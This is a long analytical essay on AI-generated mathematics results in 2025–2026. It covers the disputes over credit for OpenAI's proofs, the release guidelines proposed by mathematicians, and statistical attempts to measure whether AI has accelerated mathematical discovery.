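In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced solutions to Erdős problems before anyone had properly checked whether they were new. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, quotes a post in which Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. But GPT-5 had found the solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and it has since disappeared. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but a literature search before the announcement would have shown that none of the ten solutions was new.

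OpenAI was more careful seven months later, when it published the unit-distance counterexample with remarks by the mathematicians who had checked it, including Bloom. *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) concluded that the company appeared to have learned a lesson. The new result's importance was also a good reason for caution. In August OpenAI released a Lean proof with each of its ten results, so error checking had clearly become stricter.

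However, Lean cannot check whether an idea is new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists who read the August manuscripts found that the sphere-packing proof depended on an existing argument. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published it with a collaborator in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. Miller accused the company of research misconduct and of deliberately running "roughshod" over earlier work.

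The dispute over non-sofic groups was partly about publicity. The key step in OpenAI's proof combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers, which contradicted the company's claim that there had been no progress for a decade. OpenAI soon withdrew that claim. Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the manuscript, and blamed the company's "big PR machine". Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper that week.

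The company had already had a warning in May, when Melanie Wood, a Harvard mathematician, told Scientific American that the literature on the unit-distance problem contained very similar, uncredited ideas. She said a human who knew those papers and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice.

These complaints were about credit and did not show that any proof was wrong. Because the proofs were released quickly, outside specialists had to trace ideas through nearly 250 pages, and for a few days Astra's results looked further ahead of human work than they were. A better search before publication might have delayed the results by days or weeks, but Astra would still have solved the same number of problems.

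### Pressure over how companies release results

Mathematicians had been trying to influence the companies since at least June, when a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians released the guidelines described in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The pressure grew after the Navier–Stokes announcement. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduced in his blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to using mathematical problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also complained that companies often rushed to announce solutions, without time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work.

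Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September (Hairer 2026, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*). Martin Hairer, one of the 25 medallists, complained of "abject levels of scholarship" in recent releases. Hairer, Wood and Timothy Gowers are among the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent, unpaid group instead. OpenAI and other companies are free to ignore the group's advice.

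OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, revealed that a model in training since 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on the large number of results it already had. OpenAI said its staff were discussing how best to inform mathematicians.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes between proofs that a mathematician fully understands and proofs that nobody understands yet. It recommends releasing the first kind through the usual preprints, journals and talks. For the second, a company should search the literature, produce a readable paper and help pay for the work of understanding the result. The company need not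 delay release until somebody understands the proof, or even until there is a Lean version if that would cause "unacceptable delays".

OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October, and followed the advice only in part:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Refused |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published hundreds of results after a week |
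| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did this for ten results |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems |

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI defended its use of private models by arguing that testing them on mathematics and other sciences speeds up the development of tools for those fields. If it had agreed to stop using them, it would have had fewer results to publish, at least until it released the models and other people could try the same problems.

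Some mathematicians did not want the results at all. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) wrote that releasing over 700 files at once was "a demonstration of power" and not of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI hold results back?

OpenAI had at least 100 solutions by 21 September but did not publish them until 6 October, a delay of at least 15 days for each. Several of the papers are dated 23 September, which also suggests a delay of about two weeks, although a manuscript's date doesn't show that the text was ready for release.

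The consultation with AGMAI was probably one reason for the wait, since its purpose was to decide how to release these results, although AGMAI itself had asked for speed. OpenAI also had 722 manuscripts to prepare. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model kept producing proofs while mathematicians debated the company's earlier announcement. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, so none of its results can have waited more than 39 days.

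A delay of this length cannot hide a flood of new theorems for long. If a company solves 100 problems every month and publishes each solution three weeks later, the public still sees 100 solutions a month after the first three weeks. The delay matters more when output is growing. If output doubles every *T* days and each result takes *D* days to appear, the public sees the current rate multiplied by

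2^(−*D*/*T*)

The table applies this to the delays above and to a hypothetical delay of six months.

| Delay | Share of current output visible if it doubles monthly | If it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as for Navier–Stokes | 93% | 98% |
| 15 days | 71% | 89% |
| 39 days | 41% | 74% |
| 6 months | 2% | 25% |

If AI were producing results at 1,000 times the human rate, and that rate were doubling monthly, a 39-day delay would still leave results becoming public at about 400 times the human rate. Ordinary delays are therefore a very weak explanation for the lack of a large increase in new theorems before August. They could explain why few theorems appeared in the first month after a sudden improvement in AI, but not why this continued for a year.

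This calculation assumes that results don't have to queue for a limited number of checkers. If they did, the delay would keep growing. OpenAI avoided such a queue in October by publishing before it had finished checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

Pressure from mathematicians doesn't explain the earlier quiet either, because the medallists and AGMAI both published their views after Gowers had made his argument. The embarrassment of October 2025 came early enough that it may have made OpenAI slower to announce results, but OpenAI still announced ten at once on 1 August.

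### Unreleased models and undisclosed results

A company can keep a model private for much longer than it takes to check a proof, and nobody else can use it to attempt proofs in the meantime. The unit-distance counterexample and the ten August results came from models that the public could not use. AGMAI warned that this practice could create a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

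Private models are a good explanation for why people outside OpenAI produced few results like those of August. They also meant that outsiders were judging AI partly by older systems. Gowers, for example, judged AI's "nose" for progress by ChatGPT 5.6 Pro when OpenAI already had Astra. But private models are much weaker evidence that AI was already better than mathematicians across the field. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's original test, so a lack of users was not the only thing keeping it from solving most open problems.

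A company can keep a proof secret indefinitely, so it could completely hide a flood of new theorems. OpenAI could have afforded to build up a stock of unpublished proofs. If Astra had attempted 4,000 problems as hard as Bloom's, with the same success rate of 2 in 68, it would have solved about 118 of them. At no more than $300 an attempt, this would have cost at most $1.2 million. OpenAI may well have had more results than the ten it selected for August.

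There is little sign of a large stock of unpublished proofs, though. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that the pace of its new model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians. This would be odd if they already had hundreds of unpublished solutions from Astra. The company has an interest in making each new model look like a big step forward, but it also has a strong reason not to delay publishing famous results, since a rival may publish first. It started its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour about other people's work, and announced the proof three days after finding it.

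The hundreds of results that appeared in October are not evidence that there were many unpublished proofs in the summer, because OpenAI started training the model that produced them 16 days after Gowers published his post.

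## How the rate of mathematical discovery is measured

Gowers gave no figures for his premise that a flood of new results had not arrived. METR published figures two days later, on 14 August 2026. METR's *Notes* page credits the work to Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, who used AI agents to collect records of public discoveries in three areas. They looked for a change of pace around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might start to show. According to Human Progress' reprint of their conclusions, *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply, mathematical discovery had accelerated "somewhat", and the search for better algorithms had not accelerated dramatically.

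For mathematics, how much "somewhat" amounts to depends heavily on whether one counts papers, solved problems or only important solved problems.

### Papers

The easiest way to measure the rate of discovery is to count papers on arXiv, a free online archive where mathematicians post much of their new work. In combinatorics, they posted an average of 368 papers a month in 2025, 377 in January 2026, and 743 in July. Other subfields grew at very different rates, and combinatorics is one of the areas where LLMs do best, so its growth probably overstates the change in mathematics as a whole.

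The archive as a whole also grew quickly, from 9,869 papers in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). That is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. On 1 October the archive began limiting submissions, at first to two a month per person. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns. The total rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). But the limit makes it harder to compare paper counts from before and after 1 October, and the largest AI results were appearing around that time.

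More papers may not mean more discoveries, because AI also makes it easier to write papers that contain very little. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined about 70,000 papers from mathematics, economics and other fields and found that the number of theorems and lemmas in a typical theoretical paper had stayed flat. He also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs for errors. If authors had been using AI to check their work, the share of proofs with errors should have fallen, but if anything it rose in 2025. Brand published in June, so his data can't include most of the summer's increase.

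His figures also show how much a counting rule can matter. Among authors who were already posting papers before 2020, output per person has risen steeply if every co-author gets full credit for a paper. If co-authors share the credit, output per person has hardly changed. The difference comes from larger teams.

It is hard to say how much of the growth in mathematics papers comes from AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share acknowledging AI use was 4% in April, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. If the August shares had applied to combinatorics in July, about 186 of the 743 papers would have acknowledged AI, and about 45 would have credited it with a substantial contribution. Both numbers are smaller than the increase over the 2025 average, which was 375 papers. So either combinatorialists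 use AI far more than other mathematicians, or many authors don't mention it, or something else is also driving the growth. The rise from 4% to 25% may be partly due to a change in what authors think they should disclose.

### Erdős problems

Solved problems are a better unit, since each one is a question that somebody wanted answered. Bloom's website lists the most, but nobody knows exactly when they were solved. Bloom warns on the site that the date of a status change is only when he made the change, and that the solution may be weeks, months or decades older. METR therefore dated each solution by the year of the paper the site cites, and called the result very weak evidence.

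On that dating, the rate of solutions rose in 2024 and again in 2026. AI accounts for many of the solutions in the 2026 rise. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise, which came before anyone credited AI with solving an Erdős problem. Anyone who compares 2026 with 2023 would credit AI with both rises.

*Erdős problems in the AI era*, an online tracker, uses the dates of status changes instead:

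| Month | Problems newly marked as solved |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 |
| November | 3 |
| December | 21 |
| January 2026 | 28 |
| February | 8 |
| March | 8 |
| April | 22 |
| May | 19 |
| June | 3 |
| July | 12 |
| August | 5 |
| September | 14 |

The average is 14 a month, about two and a half times the five or six a month in Quanta Magazine's figures for the period up to August 2025. But the comparison depends on the month chosen. The rate was no higher than the earlier one in August 2026, the month of Gowers's post, and five times as high in January.

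The number of problems whose status changes from open to solved is a better measure than the total number of solved problems. Between September 2025 and 17 October 2026, the total rose by 224, to 576, but only 177 of these were changes from open to solved. The other 47 came from adding 54 problems that were already solved and removing seven through corrections. Status changes can also be recorded long after the problems are solved. The tracker lists only one change between 9 September and 17 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results. Either very few of those results settled Erdős problems, or nobody had yet updated the database.

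### Short lists of famous problems

Mathematicians have also drawn up short lists of problems they consider important. Nobody can inflate these lists by adding easy questions, and solutions usually attract enough attention that their dates are reliable. But solutions are rare, so even a large change in the rate can go unnoticed.

The most useful list of open problems is Ben Green's. METR scored 101 of its entries. Mathematicians solved 13 of these between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 44; Ma, Tang and Xu solved Problem 90; and OpenAI's Astra answered half of Problem 100 by constructing a non-sofic group. The other half, which concerns a related class called hyperlinear groups, is still open.

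At the old rate, the expected number of solutions in that time is 1.15. If solutions arrive independently, there is a 32% chance of two or more without any acceleration. If Astra's half counts as a whole solution, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 11%. The observed rate is 1.7 times the old rate by the stricter count and 2.6 times by the looser one, but neither total rules out luck. Four solutions would have been more convincing, since the chance of four or more at the old rate is only 3%. But even if AI had tripled the rate, the chance of reaching four by mid-August would have been less than 50%.

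The other lists are even less sensitive. If we expect *m* solutions in a period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*). The table applies this formula to 1 January through 14 August 2026.

| List | Solved before 2026 | Solutions expected at the old rate | Chance of none if the rate had risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's 23 problems (1900) | 12 parts | 0.06 | 55% |
| Smale's 18 problems (1998) | 4 | 0.09 | 41% |
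| Clay Institute's 7 problems (2000) | 1 | 0.02 | 79% |
| The Open Problems Project, 78 problems | 17 | 0.17 | 19% |

David Hilbert's list is the oldest, and its last solution with a clear date is Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof on sphere packing in 1998. METR split the 23 problems into 28 parts. Seven are open, and another nine are too vague, disputed or incompletely solved to use for measuring a rate. Stephen Smale wrote his list as a modern successor to Hilbert's. It includes the Jacobian conjecture, whose disproof in July is the only 2026 solution on any of these four lists in the period METR covered. Going from one solution every seven years to one in seven and a half months is an elevenfold increase, but it is based on a single solution, and there was about a 9% chance of one in that time even at the old rate.

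The Open Problems Project collects questions in computational geometry, many of which ask for a faster algorithm or a proof that none exists. Mathematicians and computer scientists had solved 13 by 2010. They have solved four more since, in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024, and none of the solutions is credited to AI. The table uses the rate since 2010. Progress has slowed, perhaps because people solved the easier problems first. METR could not check this because the project doesn't record when each problem was added.

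A flat line on a graph can mean little, as the Clay list shows. The number of solved problems on the list had not risen since Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–2003, and METR called the list too sparse to show a trend. OpenAI made its Navier–Stokes announcement 25 days after METR's assessment.

These lists can still rule out an enormous change. If mathematicians and AI together had been solving the Clay problems at 1,000 times the historical rate, the six remaining solutions should have taken about two months. No such run of solutions had appeared by August. Mathematical discovery could have sped up that much without reaching the most famous problems only if all the additional results were easier ones.

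### Partial results and importance

Most advances in mathematics don't completely solve a problem on anybody's list. Of Astra's ten results in August, only the non-sofic group counted towards any of the short lists, and it counted as half a problem. METR collected data on partial improvements, including in sphere packing and number theory, but did not think it understood them well enough to say whether they were speeding up.

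Matrix multiplication illustrates how hard it is to measure the rate of discovery. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. The exponent ω is the smallest power of *n* achievable in the limit of very large tables, and mathematicians try to prove ever lower upper bounds on it. The lowest proven bound fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Since 2010, six further improvements have lowered it from 2.3737 to 2.371339. Judged by the number of records, the field is active, with a new one every two or three years. Judged by their size, yearly progress since 2010 has been less than a hundredth of what it was between 1969 and 1990. Neither measure shows an effect of AI, because people proved every record. AI has found better ways to multiply tables of particular sizes, but these haven't lowered the bound on ω.

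Weighting by importance also changes the measured rate on Bloom's website. The tracker lists 163 changes from open to solved in the year to August 2026. Epoch AI reported Bloom's rough estimate that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems as significant and difficult as the 68 he chose for the benchmark. A mathematician who counts only problems of that standard would have too few solutions to calculate a reliable rate.

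Somebody has to decide which problems are important. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch sorted the open problems in another benchmark into tiers of significance on the advice of mathematicians. VibeMathed, a public catalogue of problems solved with AI, uses a numerical scale on which the Riemann hypothesis gets 100 points, the Jacobian conjecture 65, the unit-distance conjecture 40, a typical Erdős problem 10 and a conjecture generated by a computer program 5. The score depends only on how much mathematicians cared about the problem before anyone solved it, so publicity for the solution can't raise it. But if these scores were added up, seven typical Erdős problems would count for more than the Jacobian conjecture, which few mathematicians would accept.

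VibeMathed comes closest to showing a flood of AI-assisted solutions before Gowers's post. It lists 14 by the end of 2025, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by the middle of the year and 510 by about 9 August. The total grew by roughly 17 a month in the first quarter of 2026, 64 a month in the second, and then about 190 a month. Part of the last increase may be older solutions that contributors added when the site launched in July.

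The catalogue leaves out what people prove without AI, so it gives no human rate for comparison, but the paper counts give a rough one. Mathematicians were posting 368 combinatorics papers a month in 2025, and most research papers in the subject contain at least one new theorem. Even 190 solved problems a month, across all of mathematics, is less than the output of that one subfield. Somebody had thought these open problems worth writing down, so the average solution may well matter more than the average theorem. Still, the number of AI solutions can grow tenfold within months without AI producing more new mathematics than people do.

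### How large the increase was

| Unit | Earlier rate | Rate in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics papers | 368 a month | 743 in July | 2.0 times |
| Erdős problems newly marked as solved | 5.6 a month | 14 a month, from October 2025 | 2.6 times |
| Green's problems, complete solutions | 1.9 a year | 2 in seven and a half months | 1.7 times |
| Green's problems, with the half counted as one | 1.9 a year | 3 in seven and a half months | 2.6 times |
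| Records for the exponent ω | 6 from 2011 to 2024 | None | None |

The earlier rates mostly reflect human work, although AI must have helped write some of the 2025 papers. Gowers was right that there was no flood if a flood means ten or a hundred times the human rate, but the rates for papers and Erdős problems both suggest there was one in the weaker sense of a clear break with the past. The number of combinatorics papers doubled in six months, which would have been startling in any earlier year.

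An AI that was better and faster than every mathematician should much more than double the output, so the modest size of these increases favours his conclusion. But these are increases in all public mathematics, most of which people still produced without much help from AI. If AI alone had doubled the total, it would already have been contributing as much as all human mathematicians together.

### Software flaws and optimisation records

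METR's comparison with other fields offers a check on whether AI produces a visible surge anywhere. In computer security it did:

| Source of security flaws | All of 2025 | 2026 | Increase in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

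METR describes the acceleration in finding software flaws as sharp and the one in mathematics as likely, but the two largest series of flaw counts grew only slightly faster than the number of combinatorics papers. The very large increases were in small projects that had reported fewer than ten flaws in 2025. METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Only 26 of the 1,927 reports for Microsoft mention AI, so either most reports of flaws found with AI don't mention it, or people found many of the extra flaws in other ways.

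The growth rate of known software flaws also depends on whether all flaws are counted or only the important ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10%. The gap may narrow, since attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw.

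Optimisation records barely changed. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model with only one change to the main version, which made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves scheduling and planning problems, got 13% faster in its 2022 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants credited AI in five entries, which account for a fairly small share of the total gain.

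METR offers four possible reasons for such differences, one of which is money. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, which would buy an enormous number of attempts. But spending can't fully explain the differences, because people have also spent heavily on the contest to train language models. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked that it had produced so little that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead".

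Another possible reason is that some kinds of discovery are harder for LLMs, either inherently or because companies have trained them less on that kind of work. The third is that companies have good reason to keep faster training methods secret. OpenAI and Google have both announced training speedups from their own AI without publishing everything they found. Secrecy could hide progress in training methods, but it doesn't explain Stockfish, whose code is public.

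METR's last candidate explanation is the quality of the data, and the choice of unit probably explains part of the contrast. A security database gains an entry for every flaw, however minor, and software contains many minor flaws. An optimisation record changes only when somebody beats the best result in the world. AI that produces many competent but unremarkable discoveries will therefore add many database entries but rarely change an optimisation record. Mathematics has both kinds of measure, since papers resemble the database entries and the exponent ω is an optimisation record. Someone could therefore find a sharp acceleration in mathematics or none at all, depending on which measure they used.

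METR hoped to publish a follow-up on these explanations, but by mid-November its *Notes* page listed none. The follow-up was to draw on a model from Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare discoveries to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all the apples, while AI picks faster but reaches only those on the lower branches. If AI can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

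λe^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*h*)

where *h* and *a* measure the total effort that people and AI have put in, each multiplied by how efficiently they pick.

Suppose a list has 100 open problems, people solve 2% of the remaining ones each year, and a new AI system solves the 30 it can within a few months. People then have 70 problems left and solve only 1.4 a year instead of 2. A graph of solved problems would jump and then rise more slowly than before the system existed. An observer looking for a change of slope, as METR did, would find a dramatic acceleration in the first few months and a slight slowdown afterwards. Cunningham and Shetty expect real totals to look smoother, because companies release new models often and each human discovery can allow AI to solve more problems. Distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a series of jumps would require counts that continue through several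 generations of models, and METR's covered less than eight months of 2026.

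## The results of autumn 2026 as a test

Between 12 August, when Gowers published his post, and 4 December, people using AI settled two of the six Clay problems that were still open, and OpenAI released hundreds of other results in one day.

| Date | Days after the post | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 27 | A smoothly moving fluid can break down (Navier–Stokes) | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 55 | 372 groups of results, on open problems from most areas of mathematics | OpenAI |
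| 26 October | 75 | Three more discoveries, in analysis, complexity theory and quantum physics | OpenAI |
| 20 November | 100 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude |
| 23 November | 103 | Proof of VP ≠ VNP, on the difficulty of computing the permanent | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 4 December | 114 | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI |

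Luck does not explain these results. Mathematicians had solved one Clay problem in the 26 years before the post, and at that rate the chance of two or more solutions in 114 days is about 1 in 14,000. It is harder to tell why output rose between summer and autumn. OpenAI had a more capable model by October, tried it on many more problems, and published the results all at once. Any of these could account for the increase.

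### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. OpenAI's model proved that it can. In its example, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

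OpenAI says it responded to the rumour of 1 September by setting its new model to work on all the open Clay problems and a few others. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a breakdown, so it did not have to guess the answer. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the easier question of a fluid with no viscosity or outside force, and found a breakdown.

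OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Clay problems and gave those agents the solution to the easier problem. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), Dan Roberts, a researcher at the company, compares this role to a bumblebee's. So people did some of the pruning by choosing the problem and deciding which ideas to share.

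About 10,000 agents made up the group that found the proof. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. They used 130 billion tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems in the September effort. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives gave the cost only as "millions of dollars".

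At $6.5 million each, a thousand solutions would cost $6.5 billion. A company could use this method to settle a few famous problems, but it would need a much cheaper method to produce results in large numbers.

### What OpenAI released in October

OpenAI attributes the October results to the same internal model, and says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

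The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called 6 October "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for many years. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one standard method of approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Another paper shows that algorithms with very little memory gain no essential power from making random choices. Others give faster ways to multiply whole numbers and to compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves. The improvement is far too small to be useful in practice, but it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

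The answers in the release varied a good deal in how complete they were and how thoroughly anyone had checked them. The table gives the breakdown by Leech and colleagues, with each category's share of all the problems that OpenAI's model had tried. The categories overlap, and the numbers of full solutions, special cases and Lean proofs are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Category | Number | Share of the 372 groups | Share of about 4,000 problems tried |
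|---|---|---|---|
| All groups of results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Solutions of special cases | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Groups with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. If each of the 17 proofs belonged to a different group, the errors affected under 5% of the release. However, four days is a short time to find errors in 722 papers.

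Gowers also asked what kinds of problem suit LLMs, and he suspected that the logical form of a statement was not what mattered. That suspicion looks right. Counterexamples had dominated the famous successes he discussed in August, but they made up only about a fifth of this much larger collection, and most of the rest were general proofs.

### The solve rate

Counting every group of papers as a success gives a solve rate of about 9%, and counting only full solutions gives about 6%. These are the best figures available for a large set of problems, but they mix units, because OpenAI counts attempts by problem and results by group. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, calls the groups "result families". They average almost two papers each.

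A family may therefore answer several of the 4,000 problems. If each paper answered a different one, the solve rate would be 18%. But a single attempt can yield more than one paper. Along with its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, the model proved some of the conjecture's main consequences without relying on it. The model may also have tried some problems several times, in which case its success rate per attempt was lower.

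Some of the results also depend on others. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other results from the same release, so an error in either would remove more than one result from the count.

Leech and colleagues note that the October rate is much lower than the 45% from OpenAI's earlier announcement, citing a post by Elliot Glazer for the 45% figure. That announcement was probably the one on 21 September, which reported more than 100 solutions. If 100 solutions were 45% of the problems tried, the model had tried about 220 problems by then. It would then have tried about 3,780 more before the release and produced 272 further groups of results, a solve rate of about 7%.

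The fall from 45% to 7% would not mean that the model had become worse. OpenAI may have started with the problems that looked most promising, or the 45% may describe a list chosen for another purpose. The same model can solve 45% of one list and 7% of another. Anyone who compares 9% in October with Astra's 3% on Bloom's conjectures also has to allow for differences between the lists.

### Was this a flood?

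The October release was modest in number. The model had existed for only 39 days, so it produced the 372 groups at a rate of at least 290 a month. In 2025 mathematicians posted 368 papers a month in combinatorics alone. One company's model had therefore not caused a flood of theorems, if a flood means more theorems than people produce.

The results look very different when weighted by importance. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs, within 39 days, of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rated as the most important in mathematics, or 18% of the list. Before 2026, mathematicians had been solving about 1.8% of Ben Green's list each year. At that rate, they would have needed almost ten years to solve 18% of the 500 problems, so OpenAI's model worked about 90 times faster.

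The comparison is rough, because Green's problems come mostly from one part of mathematics and an AI system's judgement of importance may differ from a mathematician's. But the ratio would have to be overstated by a factor of nine for the true figure to be ten times the human rate. A flood in Gowers's sense had therefore arrived for important problems with a clear statement.

Bartosz Naskręcki's August forecast of more than a thousand proved conjectures a month sets a more exact threshold. The 234 full solutions over 39 days come to about 180 a month, and counting all 722 papers as separate conjectures would give only about 560. The October release does not contain a month of results at the forecast rate. The model may have done the work in less than 39 days, and 234 solutions in a single week would be a rate of a thousand a month, but the forecast was for a monthly total.

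At a solve rate of 5.9%, producing a thousand full solutions a month would require attempting about 17,000 problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total would be between $1.7 million and $17 million a month, roughly the cost of one Navier–Stokes effort, so money would not have prevented it. The supply of problems is a bigger obstacle. The 57,410 problems on the Left to Solve website would last just over three months, and the solve rate would probably fall well before they ran out.

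### A better model or more attempts?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems the company tried in order to get its ten August results. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passes on a rumour that the number was about 500 (Persiflage, 2026). He did not know how much of an insider his source was, but thought the figure was within the expected range. Ten results from 500 problems would be a solve rate of 2%, close to Astra's 3% on Bloom's conjectures.

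With that rumour, it is possible to separate the effect of the better model from the effect of trying more problems:

| Solve rate | Results from 500 problems | Results from 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in August | 10 | 80 |
| 9.3%, as in October | 47 | 372 |

If OpenAI had tried more problems without raising the solve rate, its output would have risen eightfold, to 80, compared with 47 if it had raised only the solve rate. On these figures, the number of attempts mattered more than the quality of the model, and an August model could have produced 80 results before Gowers wrote his post if OpenAI had given it enough problems.

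The figures may even overstate the improvement in the model. The ten August results were a selection, and a commenter on Calegari's blog had heard that OpenAI had plenty of others that it had not released. If so, the August solve rate was higher than 2%. OpenAI may also have added easier problems to reach 4,000. But it may instead have tried the most promising problems first, as the earlier 45% suggests. If so, the larger list was harder for the model, and the table understates the improvement.

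Calegari's reply to the commenter supports the idea that AI had produced few ordinary results because there had been few attempts. He thought it clear that AI could generate a huge number of results that would be publishable in a reasonable journal, though not necessarily a good or great one, if people had written them. He wrote this on 24 August, four days before OpenAI began training its new model.

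The batch release explains much less. Because of it, the results appeared all in one day rather than at a rate of nine or ten a day, but the model that produced them did not exist when Gowers published his argument.

A direct test would be to run an August model on the October problems, but nobody appears to have published one. Running Astra on the 372 successes alone would not be enough, because the answers are now online and a problem's presence on the list shows that some system can solve it. A better test would take 200 problems at random from the full 4,000, including the failures, and run Astra on them without internet access. At $300 a problem, this would cost $60,000. If Astra's solve rate is 3%, it should solve about six, compared with about 19 at the newer model's rate. OpenAI would have to provide the list of problems.

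The closest comparison comes from fluid dynamics. Willison reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on their problem for almost a year and used Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol extensively. On 15 August they settled the case of a fluid with no viscosity but with an outside force. OpenAI's new model settled the case without an outside force in about two days. So an August model could contribute to a major result when two experts worked with it for long enough, but the new model needed much less help.

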